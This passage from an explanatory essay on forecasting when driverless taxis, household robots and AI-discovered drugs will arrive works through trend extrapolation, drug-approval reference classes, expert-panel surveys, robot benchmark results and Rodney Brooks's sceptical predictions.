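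The share can't keep doubling for long, because it would pass 100% during 2033. New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, which Mayland also considered. Adoption is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it approaches a ceiling. A common formula for this curve is

share = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t₀ is when the share reaches half of the ceiling. While the share is small, the curve looks almost exactly like exponential growth, so early data give an estimate of k but very little information about L. The table starts with a share of 0.27% at the end of 2024, which at first doubles every year.

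| Ceiling | Share at end of 2027 | Share at end of 2030 | Share reaches 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain doubling) | 2.2% | 17.3% | Mid-2031 |
| 100% of trips | 2.1% | 14.8% | End of 2031 |
| 30% of trips | 2.0% | 11.0% | Early 2034 |

These curves would be hard to tell apart even with three years of perfect data, but the dates when they reach a 25% share differ by up to two and a half years.

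Events can also interrupt a trend. Mayland runs a pre-mortem, imagining that his forecast has failed and asking why. The forecast might have been too high because an accident led regulators to restrict the cars, or too low because regulators were lenient and Tesla turned cars already on the road into driverless taxis. One year without growth would cut his 2030 figure from 17.3% to 8.6%.

Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America projects annual shipments of humanoid robots will rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, doubling about every 13 months. The bank expects falling costs to drive the growth, with the parts for a Chinese humanoid dropping from $35,000 in 2025 to less than $17,000 in 2030. If shipments kept growing at the same pace after 2030, they would reach 10 million a year in 2033. If growth slowed to 40% a year, they would reach that level in 2036.

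The starting figure of 90,000 matters much less. It may be too low, since China alone expects to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, but raising it by a tenth would bring either later date forward by less than four months. A more serious problem is that shipments are the wrong measure for many milestones. A robot that dances at a trade fair counts the same as one that works a full shift, and counting either doesn't show when a robot will be able to clean a kitchen.

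### Choosing past cases

A reference class is a set of comparable past cases, and medicine has very good ones. The US trade group BIO counted how often drugs passed each stage of development between 2011 and 2020. It found that 57.8% passed phase 3, the same figure Teslo reports. Multiplying the rates for a drug's remaining stages gives its chance of approval.

| Stage the drug is entering | Chance of passing that stage | Chance of eventual approval |
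|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52.0% | 8% |
| Phase 2 | 28.9% | 15% |
| Phase 3 | 57.8% | 52% |
| Regulator's review | 90.6% | 91% |

These averages hide large differences between diseases. Osteoporosis drugs that enter phase 3, for example, have succeeded much more often than the average drug at that stage. A forecaster who uses a narrower class of drugs gets more similar cases but fewer of them, and five or six past trials are weak evidence about the next one.

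The other difficulty is that AI may change the process that produced the past cases. Some members of an expert panel argued this in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), noting that AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1 more often than other drugs. Sceptics on the panel replied that the same drugs had passed phase 2 at only the usual rate. If the sceptics are right, the old table still applies to the stages where most drugs fail, and AI's main effect so far is to bring more drugs to those stages.

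Robots have no equivalent table. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) uses reference classes, factory construction times and the supply of parts to estimate how fast production could grow. Including construction times and parts is a sensible safeguard, because a growth rate that another industry managed may be impossible for robots if suppliers can't make enough gears and motors. For household robots, it isn't clear which cases belong in the reference class, because these robots resemble dishwashers, driverless cars and factory robots in different ways. A forecaster who wants an early date can probably find a class that gives one.

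### Asking a panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts as people policymakers would be inclined to consult about AI. They are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

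The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys and wrote explanations for their answers. On many questions, each person gives three numbers: a median, a low number that they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high number that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
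| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Range of the middle half of people's medians on the drug question | 10–50% | 15–70% | 7–30% |
| Typical person's own low and high numbers on the drug question | 10–43% | 21–80% | 10–23% |

The experts' ride-hailing forecasts seem inconsistent with the trend. Their median for 2027 was 7.3%, which requires the driverless share to triple every year from 2024. Growth would then have to slow to about 40% a year to match their forecast of 20% for 2030. Mayland suspects that the experts assumed a close link between progress in AI and the number of cars on the road, and gave too little weight to the work of expanding city by city under different rules. His own forecast for 2030 is close to the experts' and more optimistic than the typical superforecaster's 8%, which is about what his trend would give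 after a one-year delay.

Drug discovery was the only subject on which superforecasters expected more progress than the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. One argument for a high forecast was that a few blockbusters account for a large share of drug sales, so a single AI-discovered blockbuster could raise the total a lot. But AI might instead produce many treatments for rare diseases, which would add little to sales. Forecasts for the nearer term were much lower, with an expert median of 1.6% for 2027 and 5% for 2030.

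On robotics, the panel's experts estimated what share of the panel would consider embodiment (AI's ability to act through a physical body) a serious limitation at the end of 2030. The median estimate was 50%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 30% to 75%. Optimists argued that a Waymo car is already a robot on wheels. A roboticist on the panel replied that the field is "severely data restricted", because companies have to put robots into real places to collect training data.

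Wang Xiaogang, a co-founder of the AI company SenseTime, expects that shortage to ease as the stock of robot data grows from about 100,000 hours to 10 million, according to Caixin Global (2026). A hundredfold increase would test the roboticist's explanation, because if robots still failed in unfamiliar homes, a shortage of data could not be the only cause.

The 50 per cent figure is a forecast of expert opinion, not of when any robot will arrive. Metaculus (2024), a public forecasting site, does give dates. Its median forecast for a reliable, general household robot was August 2032, with the middle half of the probability between April 2029 and June 2038. Only 53 people had contributed. Its estimate for a robot that can change a baby's diaper was July 2041, nine years later, although many parents would expect a "general" household robot to do that too.

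Opinion can also shift quickly. Metaculus once gave a 45% chance, and later a 74% chance, that a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video would cost less than $20,000 before 2030. Several humanoids already cost less than $20,000, so the remaining doubt is mostly about what the robot can learn.

Panels without fixed questions are even less useful. Caixin Global reports that industry experts at the Boao Forum in March 2026 predicted humanoids would take two to ten years to reach the market "at scale". They gave no number of robots and no probability, so their forecast would be hard to disprove.

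### Disagreement and doubt

Across LEAP's questions, Murphy and colleagues found that 51% of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty. To calculate this, they fitted a full probability distribution to each person's three numbers and then combined the distributions. Statisticians divide the variance of such a mixture into two parts:

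total variance = average of each expert's own variance + variance of the experts' averages

The variance would come entirely from disagreement if every expert were certain but gave a different number, and entirely from the experts' own doubt if they all gave the same wide distribution. On the drug question, the split was about even. The typical expert's own range was 10% to 43%, and the middle half of the experts' medians ran from 10% to 50%, so choosing a different expert could change the answer about as much as one expert's own doubt allowed.

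This affects how much confidence to place in a median. If an expert's own uncertainty accounts for 49% of the panel's variance, its standard deviation is 70% of the panel's (the square root of 0.49). Using a typical expert's range as the panel's would therefore make it about 30% too narrow.

The experts' fields explain very little of the disagreement. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, 7.8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement probably comes from vague questions. Mayland warns that 100 people may answer a vague question as if it were 100 different ones. Clearer wording would remove that part of the disagreement, but it wouldn't help anyone predict whether a drug will work.

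### Where the panel has been too slow

In late 2025, LEAP's experts forecast how well AI would do on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Their median was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The forecast was badly wrong, but a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had together already solved three.

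The institute had previously found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI's progress on three other tests. That is a reason to expect AI software earlier than the panel does. It is a weaker reason to expect robots or medicines earlier, because progress on programming tests doesn't depend on building factories or testing drugs in patients.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that the panel has started to revise its views. Experts and superforecasters rated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. In nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The median year for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Any central date based on a panel should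 therefore include the month of the survey.

AI systems may soon offer a cheaper alternative. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten) that the best AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, they had done significantly worse on conditional questions, and new tests were still under way when he wrote. That weakness matters here because many forecasts about robots and cures are conditional on powerful AI arriving.

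### Central forecasts if AI advances quickly

Experts can also give a median for each speed of AI progress, as they did for the US economy in a survey that the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues published in March 2026. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* lists the respondents as 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They expected almost no extra growth if AI progressed slowly, and 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year if it progressed moderately. Klement reports that even with rapid progress, only the AI industry's own specialists expected growth above 4% a year.

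LEAP asked similar questions in the summer of 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI advances rapidly by 2030, compared with about 2% a year recently. The median forecast also gives a 10% chance of growth of at least 10%. Both growth rates are far below the yearly doubling of physical output in Binder's automated economy, so the typical expert must expect something to stop robots from multiplying as he describes, even with very capable AI.

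The health forecasts are cautious too. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. US life expectancy, now 79, would reach 85 by 2100 in the slow case and 95 in the rapid one. Many forecasters doubt that new treatments would quickly reduce deaths from these diseases, because poverty and weak health systems keep death rates high.

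In the rapid scenario the institute described in 2025, AI independently develops new cures for cancer and does years of research in days or weeks by 2030. Experts who assume this scenario still expect Americans' life expectancy to rise by only 16 years by 2100. The institute misreported how likely its experts thought each scenario was, as the blogger titotal explained, but forecasts that assume a given scenario don't depend on those probabilities.

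These answers are evidence against treating Amodei's compressed century as a central scenario, even for a world with powerful AI. The evidence is not very strong, because people imagining far more capable AI may still start from today's growth rate or life expectancy and adjust it too little.

### When will a regulator approve an AI-discovered drug?

The drug rentosertib is a good example for a worked forecast. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule, which is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first patient in its phase 3 trial received a dose in September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, which would put it between September 2029 and September 2030.

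That estimate assumes the drug succeeds, so a forecaster also needs the chance of failure to find a median. At BIO's rates, a drug entering phase 3 has a 52% chance of approval. The chance is lower if the forecaster counts only recent phase 3 drugs for the same disease. Ziritaxestat, pamrevlumab and zinpentraxin alfa failed, while nerandomilast and inhaled treprostinil succeeded. Two successes in five, combined with the usual rate of approval at review, would mean a 36% chance.

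Rentosertib's results are promising but limited. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo, but each of these groups had fewer than 20 people. Most drugs enter phase 3 with more evidence, so 52% is probably too high.

Even with the generous figure of 52%, the chance of failure can push the median approval date back by years. Suppose that, if the drug succeeds, it has a 50% chance of approval by the end of 2030 and a 90% chance by the end of 2032. The overall chance is 0.52 × 0.5, or 26%, by the end of 2030, and 47% by the end of 2032. The median therefore falls after 2032, although the most likely time for an approval is around 2030. With the 36% figure there would be no median, because the drug would be more likely to fail than succeed.

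But the milestone needs only one success, and other companies have candidates too. If n drugs each have a chance p and their results are independent, the chance of at least one approval is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If three drugs each have an independent 50% chance of approval, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Three drugs with rentosertib's assumed odds and timing would have about a 60% chance of producing at least one approval by the end of 2030. The median date for the first approval would then fall before the end of 2030, at least two years earlier than the median for any one of the drugs.

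Independence is a strong assumption, since AI-designed drugs may share weaknesses. Suppose the methods are equally likely to work well, giving each drug an 80% chance of success, or badly, giving each a 20% chance. Each drug's overall chance is still 50%, but the chance that at least one of the three succeeds falls from 87.5% to 74%.

Changing the definition of "AI-discovered" can move the approval date more than any of these calculations. The table shows four definitions and the date each would give.

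| What counts as "AI-discovered" | Example | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds a new use for an existing drug | Baricitinib, an arthritis drug that the company BenevolentAI identified as a possible Covid treatment | May 2022 for Covid |
| Software helps people design a molecule for a known target | Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill | Late 2026 to the end of 2027, if the company applied during 2026 and the FDA agrees |
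| AI chooses the target and designs the molecule | Rentosertib | September 2029 to September 2030, if things go well |
| Researchers use AI methods that became available only after 2022 | A drug project that started in 2023 | 2033 to 2035, on the usual 10-to-12-year schedule |

Nimbus Therapeutics developed zasocitinib using the company Schrödinger's software, which simulates how molecules bind. It later sold the drug to Takeda, which reported positive phase 3 results in December 2025. Regulators usually approve the drugs they review, so a forecaster who counts zasocitinib as AI-enabled should expect the milestone about three years earlier than one who is waiting for rentosertib.

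LEAP's experts also disagreed about the definition. One wrote in 2025 that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have entered phase 3, and the institute added that this was true at the time. Zasocitinib's phase 3 trials had started in 2023, so the statement holds only if zasocitinib doesn't count as AI-discovered. Another expert asked whether the statistical methods chemists have long used to predict a drug's properties would count as AI.

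The panel's question covers only FDA-approved drugs that companies discovered "using AI methods available after 2022". On a strict reading, even rentosertib might not qualify, because Insilico was already testing it in people by early 2022. Approval in China, where Insilico ran the 71-patient trial, would not count.

The median expert nevertheless expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 1.6% of the relevant sales in 2027. That answer implies at least a 50% chance that such a drug would be on sale by then. This makes sense for an expert who counts zasocitinib as AI-discovered, but hardly for one waiting for a drug that researchers began designing in 2023.

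## The slow scenario: unreliable robots and gradual adoption

A medicine usually arrives late because a trial fails or takes longer than planned. A robot that performs its task well on camera can still arrive many years late, because it fails too often to be useful or because few people buy it.

People who expect robots to remain unreliable and spread gradually make four claims. Companies choose which demonstrations to publish, so the public sees robots at their best. A robot that has learned a task in one room often can't do it in another. Engineers remove common failures early and then spend years on the rare ones. Even when a robot works well, buyers are slow to change their equipment and habits.

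The claim about rare failures follows partly from arithmetic. A tester needs about 3,000 shirts without a failure to be fairly sure that the robot ruins fewer than one in 1,000, and about 3 million to be fairly sure that it ruins fewer than one in a million. The same arithmetic applies to a drug's rare side effects. At 40 shirts an hour, the pace of one current robot, the first test takes 75 hours and the second more than eight years. A fleet of 1,000 robots could finish the second test in just over three days, so companies learn about rare failures much faster once they have sold many robots.

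Small failure rates also add up over a long job. If a robot folds each garment correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has a 21% chance of finishing a basket of 30 without a mistake. At 99% per garment, the chance is 74%.

### Fourteen tasks in February 2026

Rivière and Denain looked for evidence of success, speed and transfer on 14 tasks, then placed each on their five-stage ladder.

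| Task | Success | Speed | Transfer | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect cables inside a PC | 100% on four rigid connectors in the open; no attempt at the full task | 27 seconds per connector | No tests inside a case | Significant limits in lab |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Robot positions planks; a person drives the screws | No figure | None shown | Early research |
| Insert small objects | 83% for threading shoelaces | 3–5 times slower than a person | None shown | Significant limits in lab |
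| Sort packages | About 95% over one hour | 4 times slower | None shown | Validated in lab |
| Pick varied warehouse items | Over 99% | Close to human | Many items, in a space built for the robot | Production |
| Cook simple meals | Unclear | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich | No new recipes | Early research |
| Water plants | No figure; spills water | Up to 2 times slower | None shown | Significant limits in lab |
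| Clean a kitchen | No figure; separate parts only | From 40% slower to over 4 times slower | Some cleaning in new homes | Significant limits in lab |
| Take out the trash | No figure; separate parts only | 10 times slower | Little evidence | Significant limits in lab |
| Fold basic laundry | 95% on t-shirts, 75% on jeans | 5 times slower for towels, at least 10 for jeans | 50 new items in a new home | Validated in lab |
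| Tidy a bedroom | No overall figure; often needs a second try | Slow; videos sped up as much as 10 times | New homes and items | Validated in lab |
| Carry a person through a building | Not measured, probably high | 3–4 km/h | Largely untested | Pilot |
| Deliver food | High, but some robots get stuck | About 7 km/h on wheels | Small zones only | Pilot |
| Navigate underwater | Probably well above 99% | 1.5 knots | Works at uncontrolled sites | Production |

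Robots were in real use for only four of the tasks, and three of those mainly involve moving around. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. The fourth task, warehouse picking, takes place in a space that the owner can design around the robot. Amazon's picking robot works in an area without people and calls for help when it can't handle an item.

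The table gives the strongest support to the claim about transfer. It also shows how little the public knows about reliability, since it has no overall success rate for five of the six household tasks. Low speed is less of a problem than unreliability, because a factory robot can work 20 hours a day and a household robot can take all afternoon if its owner is out.

Longer demonstrations are better evidence. One DYNA Robotics robot ran for 24 hours without human help and folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate. That implies about five bad napkins, which a laundry could easily tolerate.

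### Where the 12% figure comes from

According to the highlights of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, robots succeed at 12% of "real household tasks". That figure alone seems to make the case for the slow scenario. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, presented it as a finding about humanoid robots.

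In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition held entirely in simulation, software controlled a two-armed robot on a mobile base. The winners' own table, in Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge*, gives their success rate as 12.4%. They scored 26% with partial credit for unfinished tasks. According to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the robot had ten attempts at each of 50 tasks, which lasted 6.6 minutes on average and up to 14 minutes. The winners therefore completed about 62 of 500 attempts.

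The same highlights contrast the 12% with an 89.4% success rate on another test, RLBench. Both tests are simulations, although the highlights present the gap as the difference between simulation and real homes. RLBench's tasks are much shorter, such as stacking a few objects, which probably explains much of the gap. A robot that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task only 12% of the time.

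### Results from November 2026

The figure was also out of date within months. For 2026, the organizers doubled the number of tasks to 100, used seven simulated homes instead of three and cut the time limit by a quarter. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that came second, which completed 41.2% of its attempts in the official test, more than three times the previous year's winning rate.

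Half of the tasks were new, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. The 2025 winners, who entered again and finished ninth, provide a better comparison. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten tasks from both years and found that the team's success rate had risen from 20% to 36%. The robot fell less often and made fewer mistakes in the order of its actions.

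Failures of dexterity, such as missed grasps, did not decline. The team attributed 29.8 failed attempts to them in 2025 and 32.2 in 2026. The team suggests this may be because the robot now gets far enough to reach the difficult steps, but whatever the cause, dexterity had become the main obstacle.

The team's bacon-cooking results are an example of poor transfer. The score, which includes partial credit, fell from 76% to zero. In seven of the ten attempts, the bacon tray was on a fridge shelf about 41 centimetres lower than in any of the training demonstrations, a change a person would hardly notice. The lower shelf can't fully explain the drop, since the other three attempts also scored zero.

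Real robots have improved too. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, describes 12 tabletop tasks that a robot attempted 20 times each. The paper's new model succeeded 57.9% of the time, compared with 26.7% for π0.5, a widely used model from Physical Intelligence. The researchers also taught a coffee-making robot to recover from its mistakes, which raised its success rate when retrying a failed step with the paper filter from 14% to 94%.

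This kind of recovery weakens the argument from small failure rates, because a mistake no longer ends the job. These results make the slow scenario less likely than it looked in February, though they are still far from 99% reliability in an unfamiliar home.

### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies are collecting the wrong data. He starts from three successes of machine learning: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each case, engineers first converted the raw signal into a form that kept the important information. They could do this because people had spent a century or more learning to record and transmit sound, pictures and text.

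Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including roughly 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In one experiment, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took about four times as long.

Brooks notes that Tesla and the humanoid maker Figure nevertheless plan to train their robots mainly on video of people at work. He also suspects that robots learn the wrong thing. Most learn to choose their next action based on what they sense now, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Six months earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called humanoids a "few-years-away problem", according to Scientific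 American.

Brooks cites a set of challenges, including using a key and cleaning peanut butter off a hand, that his colleague, the roboticist Benjie Holson, designed to expose the limits of current robots. Holson, however, says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that he "wildly underestimated" robots that rely on vision alone. He had expected some of the tasks to require force sensing, but Physical Intelligence's robots did them with cameras and more demonstrations.

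So robots can do these things some of the time without touch, but they may still need it to do them reliably. Rivière and Denain put the average success rate on the company's challenge tasks at about 52%. The robot used its key only on a lockbox and a door, and there is no evidence that it could open other locks.

The match experiment is also less discouraging for household robots than Brooks suggests. The woman did light the match, and an owner who is out for the day won't mind if a robot takes four times as long as a person. His argument is strongest for factory work that requires both speed and fine control. It is weaker for chores such as folding towels.

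### Brooks's record as a forecaster

Brooks's scepticism deserves some weight because he has published dated predictions and scored them every year since 2018. Most of the predictions give the earliest year something could happen, while some give a year by which it will have happened. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that they have held up well but were a little too optimistic overall.

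| Prediction made in January 2018 | What had happened by January 2026 |
|---|---|
| The next big thing in AI will emerge between 2023 and 2027 | Correct: language models, in 2023, though he had not foreseen what it would be |
| No laboratory robot will carry a parcel from a vehicle into a house before 2025 | Correct: no demonstration yet |
| No driverless taxi will take passengers between arbitrary points in a major US city before 2032 | Too pessimistic by about eight years, unless remote human help disqualifies Waymo |
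| Electric cars will not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027 | Correct so far, but he considers it far too optimistic, with a share below 8.5% in 2025 |
| Two US companies will have launched people into orbit by 2022 | Too optimistic: the second did so in June 2024 |

Brooks doesn't consider the taxi prediction simply wrong, because remote staff sometimes tell Waymo's cars what to do, but a passenger riding with nobody in the driver's seat probably would. He also admits that he didn't foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase its Falcon 9 rocket launches, which grew by 38% a year for eight years.

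A prediction that something won't happen before a certain year is easier to get right, because it stays correct if the event never happens. Brooks's record is therefore good evidence that many promised dates were too early, but weak evidence about when the events will happen. He expects dexterous hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and hopes they will be by 2040. His newer prediction, that deployable dexterity will remain "pathetic" beyond 2036, has no clear test, because he says dexterity could improve markedly and still deserve the word.

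### Driverless cars from 1987 to 2026

Driverless cars are the most detailed precedent for a robot that works in public. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich. Twenty years later, a race organized by the US defence research agency DARPA convinced many people that such cars could be practical. In 2012, Brooks rode in one of Google's test cars on a public highway in California.

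| Stage | Date | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| A car drives itself on a motorway | By 1987 | – |
| Cars complete DARPA's course of city streets | 2007 | 20 years |
| Google's test car carries Brooks on a public highway | 2012 | 5 years |
| Waymo opens a paid driverless service to the public in Arizona | October 2020 | 8 years |
| Waymo can charge for rides throughout San Francisco at all hours | August 2023 | 3 years |
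| Waymo provides about 450,000 rides a week in five US cities | Late 2025 | 2 years |

Self-driving cars took 33 years to get from the motorway to the first paid service, and five more to reach 450,000 rides a week. Stanford HAI puts Waymo's fleet at about 2,500 cars in late 2025, so each car provided roughly 26 rides a day. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go provided about 11 million driverless rides in 2025, up from 1.5 million in 2022.

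By mid-2026, according to Brooks, Waymo had permission to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco alone. An estimate from August 2025 put its fleet there at 800, though the 4,000 permitted cars may not all be on the road. The company planned to double its US cities to ten during 2026, and Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, expected it to succeed. Waymo's business is large, but its vehicles are still a tiny share of the country's cars.

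Executives had promised much more. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that industry leaders made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he counts none of those as fulfilled, even late. A more lenient judge might accept some, since Brooks doesn't consider a car driverless if it needs remote help. Few would count Tesla's more recent targets as met. In October 2025 its chief executive said the company's robotaxi service in Austin would grow from about 30 cars to 500 by the end of the year. A month later the target was about 60, and the cars still carried a safety monitor on paid rides.

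Self-driving cars still have problems that would not appear in a demonstration on a quiet road. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but many stopped to ask a remote worker for confirmation. The requests piled up and the waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays people about $20 a time for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger has left open. In May 2026 it withdrew its cars from motorways after several safety incidents.

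### How quickly people adopt new machines

Brooks argues that even useful software often takes 20 years to spread, and that hardware takes longer. For instance, Microsoft adopted the free operating system Linux in 2012, 21 years after work on Linux began. He thinks a technology needs more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. He scorns a humanoid robot company's chief executive who expects humanoids to be in 10% of American homes by 2030.

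Electric cars suggest that adoption depends on policy as well as time. Their share of US car sales rose from 5.3% in early 2022 to a peak of 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025, caused by buyers hurrying to claim a tax credit before it ended. In Norway, which taxes petrol cars heavily, the share was 89% in 2024. Carmakers offered much the same technology in both countries, so a government that wanted robots to care for its ageing population could probably speed up adoption a lot.

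Growth can also be fast while numbers are small. Bank of America's projection for humanoids requires shipments to grow by about 91% a year from 2026 to 2030. That is far above Falcon 9's 38%, which Brooks calls very high for a complex technology. But Apollo Go's rides grew by about 94% a year between 2022 and 2025, so the bank's figure is possible, at least for a few years, if the robots are useful enough that customers keep ordering them.

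### Would better AI shorten the gaps?

The main objection to the driverless-car comparison is that the early development of driverless cars happened before modern AI. Robot developers can now take a model already trained on a wide range of data and adapt it to a task. Rivière and Denain describe a Toyota Research Institute test, with 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts, in which the pretrained model matched or beat single-task models on nearly all tasks.

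Pretraining also helps with transfer. Physical Intelligence trained its bedroom-tidying model on data from about 104 homes, and it performed nearly as well in new homes as a model trained in those new homes. But developers still collect extra data for hard tasks, and in early 2026 the robots in commercial use mostly did simpler work that could also be done with older methods.

Language models can now also supervise robots. In Larchenko and colleagues' simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took full control on 14 tasks that the robot model found difficult. Astra scored 64%, counting partial credit, compared with 11% for the robot model. The comparison somewhat favors Astra, because the team chose tasks on which it had done better in trials or the robot model had scored almost nothing. Each attempt took Astra a median of 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than real time, and cost tens of dollars.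 The simulation paused while Astra computed its responses, but in a real kitchen a pan of oil would keep heating during the delay.

Combining a language model with a robot model takes fewer resources but helps less. In the Shanghai system, supervision and learned corrections raised success on the 100 simulated tasks from 40.6% to 45.4%. Anthropic found that language models still slightly reduce the performance of the robot models they supervise, although the best language models help with tasks that a robot model can't do alone. Most of the progress in 2026 therefore seems to have come from better robot models, with supervisors as a useful addition.

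AI might also speed up the engineering. Larchenko and colleagues let Astra practise in a simulator, where it could save a scene, try an action and start again. It succeeded in 8 of 17 first attempts on layouts it had not seen. It also solved every short recovery task they gave it, which suggests a way to produce training data without a human operator. This could shorten the time between a first demonstration and a product. It would do less to speed up the later work of building machines, finding customers and repairing the machines sold.

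### Laundry and traffic

A laundry robot needs far less evidence of reliability than a driverless car, because its mistakes usually leave a badly folded shirt, while a car's can kill someone. American drivers travel roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so showing that a driverless car is at least as safe would take about 240 million miles without a death. Rivière and Denain think that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability could find a large market at around $20,000.

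A robot that fails at a task can also stop and wait for help. If it folds 40 shirts an hour and fails on 5% of them, it needs help twice an hour. A remote worker who takes one minute to fix each problem could look after about 30 robots. Families may not accept a stranger looking through the robot's cameras, and a forecaster has to decide in advance whether a robot that needs this much help counts toward the forecast.

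In other ways the laundry robot's job is harder than driving. Roads have lanes, signs and maps, and a car mainly has to avoid hitting things, while a household robot has to handle objects in rooms that weren't designed for it. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot because it may fall on them, so a walking robot in a home with children needs something closer to a car's level of safety than a pair of arms fixed to a folding table does. Robot vacuum cleaners may be a better precedent than cars for a machine that does only one household job. Brooks's former company has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes.

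The car's timetable can still give rough dates for the slow scenario. Suppose that by 2025 Physical Intelligence's laundry robot had reached the stage that Google's car reached in 2012. At the same pace, a paid household service would begin around 2033 and operate on a large scale in a few cities around 2038. If the robot was only as advanced as the cars in the 2007 race, those dates would be 2038 and 2043. A laundry robot's mistakes do less harm than a car's, and AI has improved, which are reasons to expect earlier dates. But the estimate rests on one precedent, and the choice of starting point alone moves it by five years.

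### What would make the slow scenario less likely

The most useful evidence would be a long, unedited test on mixed laundry in homes that the company hadn't chosen or used for training, with every failure and human intervention reported. Brooks considers the rate of human intervention the key measure for driverless taxis because it determines whether they make money, and the same is probably true of rented robots. Later, repeat orders would be better evidence than the number of robots shipped.

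Suppose a forecaster considers the central and slow scenarios equally likely and ignores the other two. They give a successful test of this kind by the end of 2027 a 40% chance in the central scenario and a 10% chance in the slow one. If the test succeeds by then, the probability of the slow scenario falls from 50% to 20%. If it doesn't, the probability rises only to 60%, because the test might well not have happened yet even if progress was on schedule.

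The next BEHAVIOR Challenge could provide evidence sooner. Between 2025 and 2026, the leading entries' success rate rose from 12.4% to 41.2%, a roughly fivefold increase in the odds of success. If the odds kept rising fivefold each year, the success rate would reach about 78% in 2027 and about 99% in 2029. Two results are too few to establish a trend. But if the rate stalled near 50% and most of the remaining failures were missed grasps, Brooks's argument about touch would look much stronger.

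## The blocked scenario: no arrival within the period forecast

A milestone is blocked if it misses the horizon because of an obstacle that more of the same work can't remove. For example, if the law bars a regulator from considering a treatment, better laboratory results won't bring it to patients until the law changes, which may never happen. A milestone that misses the horizon only because the work is slow has a long delay. A laundry robot that is ten years behind schedule would still reach the market if engineers carried on as they are.

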